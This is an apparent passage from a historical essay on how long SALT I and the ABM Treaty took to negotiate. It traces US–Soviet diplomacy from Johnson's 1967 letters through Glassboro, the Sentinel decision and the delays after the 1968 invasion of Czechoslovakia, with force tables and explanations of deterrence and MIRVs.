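# How long SALT I and the ABM Treaty took, from the 1967 American proposal to entry into force in 1972

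## The two 1972 agreements and how the length of their negotiation is measured

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I, took place between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1969 to 1972. They produced the first limits either country had accepted on its long-range nuclear missiles and on its defences against the other's missiles. The name also covers the two resulting agreements. Richard Nixon, the American president, and Leonid Brezhnev, the head of the Soviet Communist Party, signed both in Moscow on 26 May 1972.

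The formal SALT I talks took two and a half years, but the whole process, from the first American letter to entry into force, took about five years and eight months. Nearly all of the difference is time before the formal talks began. President Lyndon Johnson first wrote to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, about limiting missile defences in January 1967, and the two men met at Glassboro, New Jersey, that June. Formal talks began in Helsinki on 17 November 1969. The two countries signed the agreements in May 1972, and the agreements entered into force on 3 October.

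### What the two agreements did

The ABM Treaty limited defences against ballistic missiles. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system consists of interceptors that destroy warheads in flight and the radars that guide them. The treaty allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors apiece and had no end date. The Interim Agreement limited offensive weapons for five years. It froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and set ceilings on launchers for submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control*, a study of Nixon's secret White House recordings, classes the Interim Agreement as an executive agreement, a lesser legal form than a treaty. SIPRI's *World Armaments and Disarmament* (1974), the yearbook of a peace research institute in Stockholm, puts its unequal ceilings at up to 1,618 ICBM launchers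 for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States. The Interim Agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile.

### Why a defence can provoke more offence

The two nuclear powers agreed to leave their own cities open to attack because each hoped to prevent a war through deterrence. Deterrence here means being able to absorb a surprise attack and still hit back so hard that nobody would want to launch one. An ICBM sits in a silo at a known location, so an attacker can aim at it. A missile submarine is extremely hard to find, which makes SLBMs the weapons most likely to survive. An ABM system threatens both kinds of missile after launch.

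Late in 1966 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to build an ABM system with local defences for 25 cities. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* advised against trying to protect cities from a heavy Soviet attack. McNamara assumed that the Soviet Union needed a deterrent for the same reasons as the United States. If American interceptors weakened that deterrent, the Soviet Union would have to build more missiles, and the United States would end up no better off.

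Suppose a country can count on 200 warheads surviving an attack and believes all 200 must reach their targets to deter its rival. If the rival builds 100 interceptors that each stop one warhead, only 100 get through. The country then adds 100 warheads, so that it can launch 300 and 200 still get through. Both governments have spent a great deal of money, and the rival would suffer the same damage as before. If the interceptors fail, it would be hit by 300 warheads instead of 200.

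The reply became much cheaper with the MIRV, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, which lets one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. Earlier missiles had carried clusters of warheads but could not send them to separate targets (Norris and Cochran 1997, *US – USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*). The American Minuteman III, an ICBM with up to three MIRV warheads, first went on alert in August 1970. Replacing a single-warhead missile with a Minuteman III adds two warheads, so 50 replacements offset the 100 interceptors in the example. The Poseidon, an American SLBM, carried about ten warheads, and a submarine held sixteen Poseidons. Refitting one submarine therefore adds about 144 warheads, more than enough to offset the 100 interceptors.

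If anything, the example overstates how effective the defence would be. According to McNamara, the US Army's 1959 plan for Nike-Zeus, an early American ABM system, called for firing three interceptors at each incoming missile. At that rate, 100 interceptors would stop 33 missiles.

MIRVs could also be used to attack an enemy's missiles in their silos. If two countries each have 100 single-warhead missiles, an attacker must fire all of its missiles to aim one warhead at every enemy silo. If its missiles carry three warheads each, it can cover all 100 silos with 34 missiles and have 66 left. In practice the warheads also have to be accurate enough to destroy a hardened silo, and Soviet ones were not very accurate at this time. But the worry was reasonable, and it meant that MIRVs, the standard answer to missile defence, made land-based missiles less safe.

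McNamara made the argument publicly on 18 September 1967. The U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) quotes him warning that Moscow would respond to a heavy American system by moving to "so increase their offensive capability as to cancel out our defensive advantage". He was also announcing an ABM deployment at the time. This was largely consistent with his 1966 memorandum, which had allowed that a limited system, at about $4 billion, might be worth having against China's much smaller force. The Soviet leadership did not find the argument obvious. When McNamara presented it to Premier Kosygin earlier, over lunch at Glassboro, Kosygin was "bemused", according to the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents.

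The theory partly fits what the two countries did. Fear of Soviet defences helped to start the American MIRV programme, but it does not explain why the programme continued. The Soviet Union was building an ABM system around Moscow, which McNamara expected to have 96 launchers by 1970–71, and the United States responded with MIRVs far out of proportion to it. By SIPRI's estimate, American missiles carried 1,710 independently targetable warheads in mid-1969 and 4,146 three years later, an increase of about 25 for every launcher expected at Moscow. Some of the excess was a precaution, because McNamara wanted to plan as if all the major Soviet cities would have defences by the early 1970s. The ABM Treaty removed that reason, but as SIPRI points out, the United States went on installing MIRVs at the same rate.

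### The balance of forces, 1966–1972

The Soviet Union was catching up while these arguments went on. The launcher figures below are SIPRI's, for the middle of each year. The warhead figures, which include weapons on bombers, are official American estimates that SIPRI reprints.

| Mid-year | US ICBMs | Soviet ICBMs | US SLBMs | Soviet SLBMs | US warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
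| 1966 | 934 | 338 | 592 | 0 | no figure | no figure |
| 1967 | 1,054 | 722 | 656 | 0 | 4,500 | 1,000 |
| 1968 | 1,054 | 902 | 656 | 32 | 4,200 | 1,100 |
| 1969 | 1,054 | 1,198 | 656 | 128 | 4,200 | 1,350 |
| 1970 | 1,054 | 1,498 | 656 | 224 | 4,000 | 1,800 |
| 1971 | 1,054 | 1,527 | 656 | 336 | 4,600 | 2,100 |
| 1972 | 1,054 | 1,527 | 656 | 444 | 5,700 | 2,500 |

The Soviet launcher columns run a year or two ahead of the missiles that Moscow could have fired, because SIPRI counts a silo from the start of construction and a submarine from its launch. SIPRI also leaves out older submarines with short-range missiles. In a February 1971 report to Congress, Nixon put the number of operational Soviet ICBMs at 1,109 at the end of 1969 and 1,440 a year later. By both SIPRI's count and Nixon's, the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in ICBMs by the end of 1969. The Soviet buildup was faster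 than Washington had expected. McNamara's memorandum had forecast between 800 and 1,100 operational Soviet ICBMs by mid-1971.

By 1972 the estimates had converged. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Missile Launchers* (1972), dated four days before the signing in Moscow, lists 1,527 operational ICBM launchers and 91 under construction. The total, 1,618, equals the Soviet ceiling in the Interim Agreement.

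As the Soviet Union caught up, both sides gained reasons to agree to a freeze. In 1966 the United States had almost three ICBMs for every Soviet one, and its modern submarines had no Soviet equivalent. A freeze then would have made Soviet inferiority permanent, and it is hard to see why Moscow would have signed one. By 1970 a freeze would have preserved a Soviet lead in ICBMs. The United States had stopped adding launchers, while the Soviet Union added about 300 ICBMs a year between mid-1968 and mid-1970, so each year without an agreement increased the number of Soviet missiles that a freeze would leave in place. Nixon told Congress in the same report that, perhaps for the first time, the balance allowed an agreement that gave neither side an advantage.

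The timing fits this account reasonably well. Moscow agreed to talks in mid-1968, when it had 902 ICBM silos built or under construction and could expect to reach parity. An American assessment from the late 1960s, held by the National Security Archive, judged that the Soviet feeling of inferiority must have declined. But these are American inferences about Soviet motives. Parity can explain only why an agreement became possible, and much of the delay had other causes.

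The parity was also limited. The American lead in warheads shrank until 1970 and then grew again as MIRVs entered service. In mid-1972 the United States also had 525 strategic bombers to the Soviet Union's 140, and it had forward-based systems, which were aircraft in Europe and Asia or on carriers that could reach Soviet territory with nuclear weapons. According to the CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack*, the Soviet total in October 1972 included 120 ICBM launchers that might have been meant for targets in Europe, though their missiles could reach the United States. Because their arsenals differed so much, the two governments had to agree on which weapons counted as "strategic" before they could agree on numbers, and Garrity and Mahan report that the preliminary discussions showed them to be far apart.

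### The stages of a negotiation

To say where the time went, one has to divide the process into stages.

| Stage | What happens | SALT I |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | One government asks the other to negotiate | January 1967 |
| Acceptance | The other government agrees to hold talks | July 1968 (public announcement) |
| Formal talks | Delegations meet under instructions from their governments | From 17 November 1969 |
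| Signature | Leaders sign the final texts | 26 May 1972 |
| Approval | Each country's own institutions give their consent | August and September 1972 |
| Entry into force | The agreements become binding | 3 October 1972 |

The time from the proposal to the first formal session is the pre-negotiation phase. Acceptance is the least clear-cut stage, because a government can agree to talk and then not do so. Johnson announced in July 1968 that the two countries would begin discussions, but Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August, and the talks did not take place until his successor, Richard Nixon, was in office. The formal stage is also complicated, because it had two channels. Gerard Smith and Vladimir Semenov led the official delegations in Helsinki and Vienna, while Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, bargained in secret with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin.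 A legislature can still reject an agreement after it is signed, and SALT I took another four months to enter into force.

The end date is therefore easy to fix, but the starting date is harder. Short histories often begin with Glassboro, as Garrity and Mahan do, though Johnson's first letter came five months earlier. That difference is small in a process of nearly six years, but it determines whether the formal talks or the wait for them took longer. The talks lasted 30 months, while the wait was about 29 months counted from Glassboro and 34 counted from the letter. Garrity and Mahan also write of a three-year effort by the Nixon administration, which is a fair description of Nixon's part but leaves out Johnson's two years.

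Each of these starting points suits a different question. November 1969 is the right one for measuring how long delegations need once they start meeting. The count has to start with the letter of January 1967 if the question is how long a government may wait for a binding agreement after first proposing one, even though nobody was negotiating for much of the next two years.

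## January 1967 to July 1968: the American proposal and the Soviet delay

Lyndon Johnson proposed talks in January 1967 because he would soon have to decide whether to build an ABM system, and an agreement with Moscow was his best chance of not having to build one. The idea was partly Soviet. According to the Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (2023), in *On Libya, Antimissile Defense, as Well as Other Autobiographical Events*, Moscow told Anatoly Dobrynin, its ambassador in Washington, on 18 March 1966 to sound out the Americans about limiting ABM systems and offensive weapons together. Dobrynin raised this with William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, who showed little enthusiasm for combining the two. If Foster had taken it up, the negotiation might have begun ten months earlier.

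### The American argument over missile defence

*Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967*, a memorandum by Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, describes two Soviet systems that worried Washington. One was the limited ABM system around Moscow, which most intelligence analysts thought a heavy attack could penetrate. The other, the Tallinn system, covered much more of the country. The analysts disagreed about whether it could stop missiles or only aircraft. Evidence from December 1966 suggested it could stop only aircraft, because some of its units were not linked to the radar needed to track missiles.

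The Joint Chiefs of Staff took both systems seriously. According to the *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966), their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, asked Johnson to start at once on their 25-city system, which would cost $800 million in the first year and $10 billion over a decade. Wheeler thought the system might save 30 to 50 million American lives in a nuclear war. He said that no one could predict the Soviet response, but that deterrence was a state of mind and an American ABM system would strengthen it whatever the Soviet Union did.

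McNamara replied with casualty estimates. If the United States built the $10 billion system, the Soviet Union did not respond, and the United States then struck first, the Soviet Union would lose 70 million people and the United States 15 million. Soviet planners would find this unacceptable, so they would add missiles until they could again kill about 80 million Americans. The United States would then have to expand both its defences and its offensive forces. McNamara expected this to continue for two decades, cost each country $30–40 billion, and leave neither any safer. Johnson asked whether the United States would be better off if the Soviet Union did not react. McNamara agreed that it would, but called the absence of a Soviet reaction "inconceivable". The dispute depended on this prediction, which nobody could test without building the system.

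McNamara admitted that it was hard to win support for his position, because he appeared to be denying Americans a protection that Moscow was providing for its own people. He guessed that 40 per cent of Congress would favour an ABM system, 25 per cent would oppose it and the rest were open to persuasion. Congress had voted $165 million for ABMs the year before, but when McNamara asked what the money was for, he found that the members did not know and just wanted to move in that direction. Johnson asked twice for a middle course. One option was a limited or "thin" system, which might protect American missile silos and stop an accidental launch, a small Soviet attack or a future Chinese one, while the government found out whether Moscow would negotiate.

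On 4 January 1967, Johnson heard from four present and former presidential science advisers and a former Pentagon research director, all of whom opposed the heavy system. Jerome Wiesner, who had spent years working on defences, said that ABMs on both sides would lead to more deaths in a war, because each country would overbuild its offensive forces to compensate. The scientists differed over the thin system. George Kistiakowsky wanted a major diplomatic effort first, with perhaps some money for slow-to-build components as leverage. Donald Hornig was inclined to support a thin system if it helped to get a freeze. McNamara estimated that the thin system would cost $4.2 billion, and probably 25 to 50 per cent more in practice. His estimate for the heavy system had reached $40 billion over ten years. He called the case for a thin system "marginal". He thought it might push Moscow to negotiate,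 but warned that such a programme would be almost impossible to stop once it had begun.

Six days later, in his State of the Union message, Johnson said that the United States would not need missile defences if it could agree with Moscow to curb the arms race, and he requested money for a limited system in case it could not.

### The letters of early 1967

The Soviet government had given Johnson some reason for hope. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history of its work under Johnson, Dobrynin signalled interest in December 1966 to Llewellyn Thompson, soon to be ambassador in Moscow. On 18 January Dobrynin gave the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, a more formal message that the Soviet government would consider limits on ABM systems together with limits on offensive weapons, and "in close association" with general and complete disarmament, an old Soviet proposal that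 had no prospect of success.

Johnson's letter to Kosygin is dated 21 January, and Thompson handed it to the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, on the 27th. Johnson warned that a Soviet ABM system would put him under pressure to build one too and to add offensive weapons. He proposed talks, in Geneva or elsewhere, on a stable balance of forces that each country could verify as far as possible by its own means. By the end of January, Thompson had also delivered a statement accepting Moscow's main stated condition, that the talks cover offensive as well as defensive weapons.

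Kosygin had not yet answered when he visited London in February. At a news conference there, he said that defensive systems prevented deaths and did not cause the arms race. He was blunter in private with the prime minister, Harold Wilson, and the foreign secretary, George Brown. According to an American official's notes from the British record, in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), he called the preference for cheaper offensive weapons "obscurantism and misanthropy" and asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with killing people as cheaply as possible. But he also said that he fully understood how one side's defences stimulated the other side's offence. He said he did not want to develop ABM systems, which were very costly, and that his government had made no final decision.

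Kosygin replied to Johnson on 27 February that his government was "prepared to continue the exchange of views", as quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the correspondence. Gromyko gave Thompson a much less encouraging statement the next day. He complained that the Americans were using "stability" as an excuse to preserve the existing strategic situation, and he wanted both countries to cut their offensive missiles to strictly limited and equally safe levels.

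Johnson announced on 2 March that Kosygin was willing to discuss both offensive and defensive missiles, but the date and place were still open. Reporters overstated this. A month later, Roberts (1967) wrote in the *Washington Post* that the two countries "now are embarked on negotiations".

Senior American officials met on 14 March but could not agree on what to propose. The disarmament agency wanted to curtail ABMs, ICBMs and missile submarines, and to check compliance through American intelligence alone. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the ABM option, rejected any limit on missile improvements such as MIRVs and, like the CIA, distrusted verification without inspectors. The officials nevertheless decided to ask for talks. Before Thompson approached Gromyko, Rusk advised him that even a short exchange about the Tallinn system might make an American ABM programme unnecessary. On 23 March Thompson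 told Gromyko that the United States was ready to start talks in Moscow on 12 April, but Gromyko never replied.

### Glassboro, 23 and 25 June 1967

The next chance came unexpectedly in June 1967, when Kosygin flew to New York for a special session of the United Nations General Assembly after war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The governor of New Jersey suggested Glassboro, a college town about halfway between New York and Washington, as a place for him to meet Johnson. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, it was announced only on the evening of 22 June, and the two men were talking by 11:30 the next morning.

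The fullest account of what Johnson and Kosygin said about missiles is a digest by the State Department's executive secretary, Read, in *Discussion of ABMs and Strategic Arms Limitation at Glassboro*. He seems to have compiled it eight months afterwards, when Johnson's advisers were discussing what Kosygin had agreed to. Johnson began by saying that Kosygin had accepted the idea of talks three months earlier and that nothing had happened since. He wanted to announce that day that the talks would take place, and said they would be a step forward even if the two countries disagreed. Kosygin answered that offensive weapons, much more than ABMs, were the root of the tension in the world.

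Over lunch, McNamara urged limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. (Read dates the lunch to 23 June, but a National Security Archive photograph caption gives the 25th.) Kosygin asked what mankind could gain from giving up ABM systems while the two countries went on developing other weapons, and said he would agree with McNamara if the talks covered everything. McNamara said they would. Kosygin then returned to a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. He considered this a commercial approach to the problem, as he had in London, and that afternoon he told Johnson he was still shocked by it.

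Kosygin probably understood the action-reaction argument and disliked it, although the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that he had apparently failed to understand McNamara's explanations. The London record shows that he had already described the argument accurately to Wilson and Brown. McNamara's comparison of costs gave him an easy reason to dislike it.

On 25 June Johnson asked twice when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin first said that discussing cuts in military budgets would be academic while the war in Vietnam continued. He then objected that the Americans wanted to discuss only weapons systems. He offered to return from Moscow with a delegation of experts if Johnson really wanted disarmament, but also said he saw no real possibilities until the Vietnam war ended and the Middle East was settled. After another lunch Johnson asked again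 for a time and place. Kosygin replied that the two conflicts had to be dealt with first because both bore directly on arms.

Johnson and Kosygin parted without agreeing on a date, place or agenda for talks. They agreed that any talks should cover offensive as well as defensive weapons, but Johnson had already conceded that in January. The new obstacle was linkage, meaning that progress on one issue depended on the other side's conduct elsewhere. Kosygin wanted American concessions in Vietnam before he would discuss missiles, and Johnson would not make them just to open negotiations.

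### Sentinel

Johnson had held back from deploying an ABM system to give talks a chance, but this had achieved little by the end of the Glassboro summit. China gave him another reason to deploy one, because it had tested a thermonuclear device on 17 June and a congressional committee estimated that it could have ICBMs by the early 1970s. The thin system that Johnson's advisers had discussed in January became Sentinel, which McNamara announced on 18 September 1967 as a defence mainly against China. In the speech, quoted in Russian Life (2007), he insisted that the decision did not make an agreement with Moscow any "less urgent or desirable".

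Thompson gave Gromyko an advance copy of the speech, asked again for a time and place, and said that the United States would bring concrete proposals. The proposals existed only in a paper by Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, that nobody formally approved. Kohler proposed freezing offensive missile launchers and allowing each country up to 1,000 ABM launchers, five times as many as the ABM Treaty later permitted. He also proposed that the United States reduce its ICBM launchers to the Soviet number if the Soviet Union cut its medium-range, intermediate-range and submarine missile launchers to a combined 656.

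McNamara may still have hoped that a thin system would push Moscow into negotiating, but the Soviet government showed little interest that autumn and agreed to talks only after he had left office.

### How Moscow came to accept in 1968

Johnson wrote to Kosygin again on 22 January 1968, stressing that he was not seeking a military advantage, but got no immediate response. By spring the two governments were close to finishing another agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It forbids countries without nuclear weapons to acquire them and commits the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race. Many of the countries renouncing nuclear weapons wanted evidence that the superpowers would restrain themselves too, so the treaty gave Johnson an occasion to try again.

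Johnson's officials spent April arguing over what to propose to Moscow. Charles Bohlen, a veteran Soviet specialist at the State Department, wanted to propose a ban on new fixed land-based launchers. Foster objected that Moscow would think this heavily favoured the United States, and preferred a letter of principles. The Joint Chiefs also objected to Bohlen's plan, because one of their criteria for any agreement was that the United States should keep its overall numerical superiority. On 30 April Johnson decided to send a letter without a proposal, which avoided the internal dispute and gave Moscow nothing specific to reject.

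The letter, dated 2 May, asked Kosygin to join in announcing talks during the United Nations debate on the new treaty. Kosygin had not answered when the debate ended on 12 June. On 21 June he wrote that he hoped for a more concrete exchange "before long", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the 1968 letters. Johnson replied the next day, proposing to make the announcement on 1 July, when the treaty would open for signature. Kosygin accepted on 27 June. The same day, Gromyko told the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet legislature, that his government was ready to exchange opinions on limiting and reducing strategic weapons.

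At the signing ceremony in Washington, Johnson announced that the two governments had agreed to begin discussions "in the nearest future" on both offensive missiles and defences against them, but he gave no date or place. Kosygin made no matching statement. His government published a memorandum on disarmament that listed missile talks as one of nine items. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia seven weeks after Johnson's announcement disrupted plans for the talks and a summit.

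### Explaining the delay

Within five weeks of Thompson delivering the first letter, the Soviet government said it was willing to talk, but it took another sixteen months to agree to an announcement. The table lists the American approaches and the Soviet answers, drawn from the State Department's notes and the history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

| American approach | Soviet answer | Time taken |
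|---|---|---|
| 27 January 1967: Thompson delivers Johnson's first letter | 27 February: willing to continue exchanging views | 31 days |
| 23 March 1967: proposal to start in Moscow on 12 April | None | – |
| 23 and 25 June 1967: Johnson asks at Glassboro for a time and place | Vietnam and the Middle East must come first | Same day |
| September 1967: Thompson asks again, before the Sentinel speech | Little interest | – |
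| 22 January 1968: new letter from Johnson | No immediate response | – |
| 3 May 1968: Dobrynin receives Johnson's next letter | 21 June: hopes for a more concrete exchange | 49 days |
| 22 June 1968: Johnson proposes a joint announcement | 27 June: accepted | 5 days |

Slow collective decision-making can explain some of this delay. Kosygin was not free to settle such questions alone, and he said at Glassboro that he would have to consult Moscow. The CPSU Politburo's *On Cde. A.N. Kosygin's Answer to Johnson's Letter from 30 July 1968* (1968) shows the party's ruling committee formally approving one of his replies nineteen days after the date of Johnson's letter. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected, recalled in Time's *Breaking with Moscow* that Brezhnev increasingly ignored Kosygin's views and eventually pushed him out of foreign affairs, so Johnson may have been writing to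 the wrong man. According to the State Department's *Summary* of its records from these years, Dobrynin also told Kohler after Glassboro that Moscow had no fixed policy towards the United States and discussed everything case by case. But the same system produced an answer in five days in June 1968. Its procedures might explain a delay of weeks, but not why a proposal from March 1967 got no reply at all.

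There is plenty of evidence that Soviet leaders believed in missile defence. Kosygin defended ABM systems publicly and privately in London, and again at Glassboro. Tigay (2012), in *Pravda Told the Truth*, cites research by the historian Victor Gobarev, who found that Soviet marshals and parts of the arms industry lobbied for missile defence and eventually won over most of the Politburo. Yet the March 1966 instruction to Dobrynin shows that Moscow was willing to explore limits on ABMs before Johnson asked, provided that offensive weapons were included. Johnson accepted this condition in January 1967. Soviet enthusiasm for missile defence probably made the subject harder to discuss, but it did not rule out talks.

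Soviet as well as American evidence supports the parity explanation for the delay. On the day of Johnson's announcement, the ABC correspondent Downs (1968) argued in *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* that the Soviet general staff would never have approved the talks unless Moscow felt it had caught up. This was an American inference, but Gromyko's statement of February 1967 is direct Soviet evidence that Moscow objected to freezing the balance as it then stood. His suspicion was well founded, since two weeks later Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, told his colleagues, as an argument for an immediate freeze, that it would leave the United States with a clear lead in ICBMs. Rusk saw the problem, and the unanswered message of 23 March promised that the United States would not try to "freeze an advantage" for either side.

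Gromyko, however, asked for reductions and did not say that he wanted time to catch up. His silence proves little, since a government waiting for parity would have been unlikely to say so, but it is still an inference that the Soviet Union delayed talks because it considered the balance unfair. By mid-1968 it was quickly closing the gap in ICBMs, which fits a decision to begin talks whose results would come later.

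Kosygin himself blamed the delay on Vietnam. The State Department historians accept this explanation, writing that Soviet leaders delayed arms control by linking it to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East. But Moscow signed other agreements during the war. It signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons from orbit, on the day Thompson delivered Johnson's letter, and it worked on the Non-Proliferation Treaty throughout. American diplomats in Moscow spoke of a "controlled" freeze, in which the Soviet government made exceptions for whatever it badly wanted. On this reading, Vietnam was enough reason to put off missile talks only because Moscow was in no hurry to have them.

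The war also became less of an obstacle in 1968. On 31 March Johnson restricted the bombing of North Vietnam and said he would not run for re-election. A secret Soviet party report from April, translated by the CIA (1968), presents the American impasse in Vietnam as proof that Soviet policy was correct and commits the Politburo to continuing its aid. Soviet leaders who thought the war was proving them right could negotiate with Johnson without appearing to abandon Hanoi. Kosygin accepted talks while the war continued, without the settlement he had demanded at Glassboro.

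The Non-Proliferation Treaty better explains why Moscow agreed in the particular week it did, which none of these explanations accounts for. Brezhnev told the party's Central Committee in April 1968 that the treaty would keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. In *Excerpts from Leonid Ilyich Brezhnev's speech at the April 1968 Plenum* (Brezhnev, 1968), he attacked Romania for trying to tie the treaty to nuclear disarmament, arguing that joining the two questions would leave the world with neither agreement. In May, Soviet diplomats rejected an American proposal to mention strategic missiles in the treaty's disarmament article. They had good reason to keep the subjects apart while other countries could still demand amendments. The General Assembly commended the treaty on 12 June by 95 votes to 4, and Kosygin's first encouraging letter followed nine days later. Brezhnev did not discuss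 missile talks in those excerpts, so the connection is inferred from the sequence of events. But by late June, agreeing to talks no longer put the treaty at risk, and announcing them at the signing would help both governments persuade the remaining countries to join.

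## August 1968 to November 1969: Czechoslovakia, a new president and the late start

Johnson's announcement of 1 July 1968 left open when and where the talks would begin and who would conduct them. The two governments nearly settled these questions in seven weeks. On 19 August Moscow invited Johnson to the Soviet Union, and by then Kosygin had a letter ready proposing a date and a city for the arms talks. On the evening of 20 August, Dobrynin went to the White House to tell Johnson that Soviet troops were entering Czechoslovakia. The first formal session of the arms talks took place 454 days later.

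### The plans of August 1968

Johnson and Kosygin were arranging for delegations to open the arms talks and for Johnson to meet the Soviet leaders at a separate summit.

Kosygin (1968), in *Text of letter from Chairman of the USSR Council of Minister*, proposed that special delegations meet for the arms talks in Geneva on 30 September, just after a conference of non-nuclear states there. The Politburo approved this reply on 18 August. On 19 August, Dobrynin gave Rusk a handwritten note containing the summit invitation. Rostow (1968), in *Telegram From the President’s Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, forwarded the text to Johnson, who was flying to Detroit.

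| Document | Meeting | Place and date | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosygin's draft letter, 18 August | Delegations | Geneva, 30 September | 22 August suggested |
| Soviet note, 19 August | Summit | Soviet Union, with Leningrad acceptable, in the first ten days of October | Soon, no date given |
| Record of Dobrynin's visit, 20 August | Summit | First ten days of October | 10 a.m. on 21 August |
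| American plan, November | Summit | Geneva, 16–17 December | None |

The documents therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. The announcement planned for 21 August was about the summit, and the one suggested for 22 August was about the arms talks. Geneva appears as a summit site partly because Johnson tried again in December to arrange one. Rusk and Dobrynin had also considered Geneva and Leningrad on 1 July for a meeting that summer.

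At 7:05 p.m. on 20 August, Dobrynin telephoned Rostow to say he had a message for the President, Time reported. The State Department's *Summary of Meeting* (1968) covers the 27 minutes he then spent with Johnson. Johnson first described a colour film of Glassboro he had just watched. Dobrynin then read out a statement saying that the Czechoslovak government had asked its allies for military help and that Soviet units had orders to enter the country. Alexander Dubček's reformist government had made no such request. The Soviet government hoped the move would not harm relations with the United States.

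Johnson said he would study the message with Rusk in the morning. He then asked Dobrynin what had happened about his announcement, explaining that he wanted to brief people over breakfast before it went out. They went on to discuss the date of the visit and the flag of Texas. Johnson may not have grasped the statement at once, since he had said he was hard of hearing and admitted missing a word or two. But Rostow had summarised it for him accurately before he brought up the announcement, so it seems more likely that he did not yet see why the invasion should stop the summit.

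Clark Clifford, who had replaced McNamara as secretary of defense, warned Johnson in late July that Soviet troops might intervene and advised him not to rush into a meeting with Kosygin. The State Department's historians conclude that Johnson did not understand how serious the crisis was. The Soviet leaders also seem to have misjudged how it would affect the talks. On 17 August the Politburo resolved to invade, and the next day it approved Kosygin's letter, which suggests that its members did not expect the invasion to prevent the talks.

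The White House postponed the announcement. *NSSM-28 Report* (Smith, 1969), a study for the next administration, records that Washington never formally answered the offer of 30 September.

### What the Americans would have proposed

Johnson's officials finished their negotiating position despite the invasion. A committee of senior officials, formed on 7 July, agreed in August on a basic proposal, instructions for the delegation and an opening statement. At its meeting on 7 August, Rusk told the members that their job was to work out how to reach an agreement safely, not to look for reasons why it could not be done. Johnson approved the position on 27 August, a week after the invasion.

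According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history, the proposal would have frozen the number of missile submarines and of land-based launchers for long-, intermediate- and medium-range missiles. It would have banned mobile land-based missiles and ABMs at sea, and allowed each country the same number of fixed ABM launchers. It did not cover aircraft, air defences or MIRVs, and the committee decided that MIRV flight tests should go ahead on schedule.

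American negotiators were to ask for some inspection, which officials called "selective direct observation", but could settle for satellites and other national technical means. This was a big change from April, when the Joint Chiefs had insisted on more than unilateral intelligence. Inspection would have been particularly useful at the Tallinn sites, where Washington still wanted assurance that the interceptors could not be upgraded to stop missiles. Without that assurance, it intended to count the interceptors against the Soviet ABM limit.

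The Joint Chiefs still opposed limits on ABM radars because they thought radars built for other purposes might be counted by mistake. But the delegation could probably have gone to Geneva on 30 September before this was settled.

Moscow would have had good reason to object to the proposal, which would have frozen the Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe without limiting American bombers and forward-based systems. The Defense Department expected Soviet negotiators to see it as a possible threat to their deterrent and to ask for tighter ABM limits or a ban on MIRVs. Talks in September 1968 would therefore have been unlikely to produce a quick agreement.

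### Johnson tries again

Johnson kept pursuing a summit after the invasion. The source notes in the State Department's *Strategic Arms Control and the Abortive Summit July-December 1968* show that by 5 September Thompson had instructions for a conversation with Dobrynin, and that the two men spoke the next day. On 13 September, in a note quoted by the State Department, the Soviet government said it was ready to exchange opinions on Vietnam at a summit. Three days later Rostow gave Dobrynin a statement of principles for the missile talks. The first principle was to "achieve and maintain" a stable deterrent by limiting both offensive and defensive missiles. Within four weeks of the invasion, the two governments were again discussing the substance of an agreement.

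Moscow accepted Rostow's principles after adding one word. It also proposed some of its own, including that neither side should gain a military advantage and that both should have equal security. The Pentagon worried that the word "achieve" might imply that deterrence did not yet exist and that the United States would have to accept equal numbers of some weapons. It wanted to remove "equal" for a similar reason. But the two countries had already endorsed equality in a joint statement in 1961, so American officials instead changed the phrase to say that security should be "assured equally for both sides". They sent the revised draft to the NATO allies and Japan in mid-January 1969, four months after Rostow had handed over the first version.

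Officials in Washington were more resistant to holding an actual meeting. On 6 September the State Department proposed consulting the allies about the talks, but it did not go ahead because the Joint Chiefs objected over Czechoslovakia. Bohlen told Rusk that a summit would look like condoning the invasion and would undercut American efforts to strengthen NATO. Even Rostow thought that Moscow would first have to set a date for withdrawing its troops. On 17 October Adrian Fisher of the disarmament agency urged Rusk to recommend immediate talks to Johnson. Fisher argued that a new administration would take months to get ready, and that MIRV tests in the meantime might wreck the negotiation. Rusk declined to pass this on.

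Nixon won the election on 5 November. After a lunch with Dobrynin, Rostow (1968) reported on 14 November, in *Information Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, that Moscow was "clearly ready to go". He thought the details of the principles mattered much less than exchanging initial positions before Johnson left office, since the next administration could continue from there. He also thought talks would give the Soviet Union a reason to behave well over Berlin and Eastern Europe, because it would not want the talks broken off. But Johnson needed Nixon to agree, and Rostow saw little leverage over Nixon beyond an appeal to statesmanship and self-interest.

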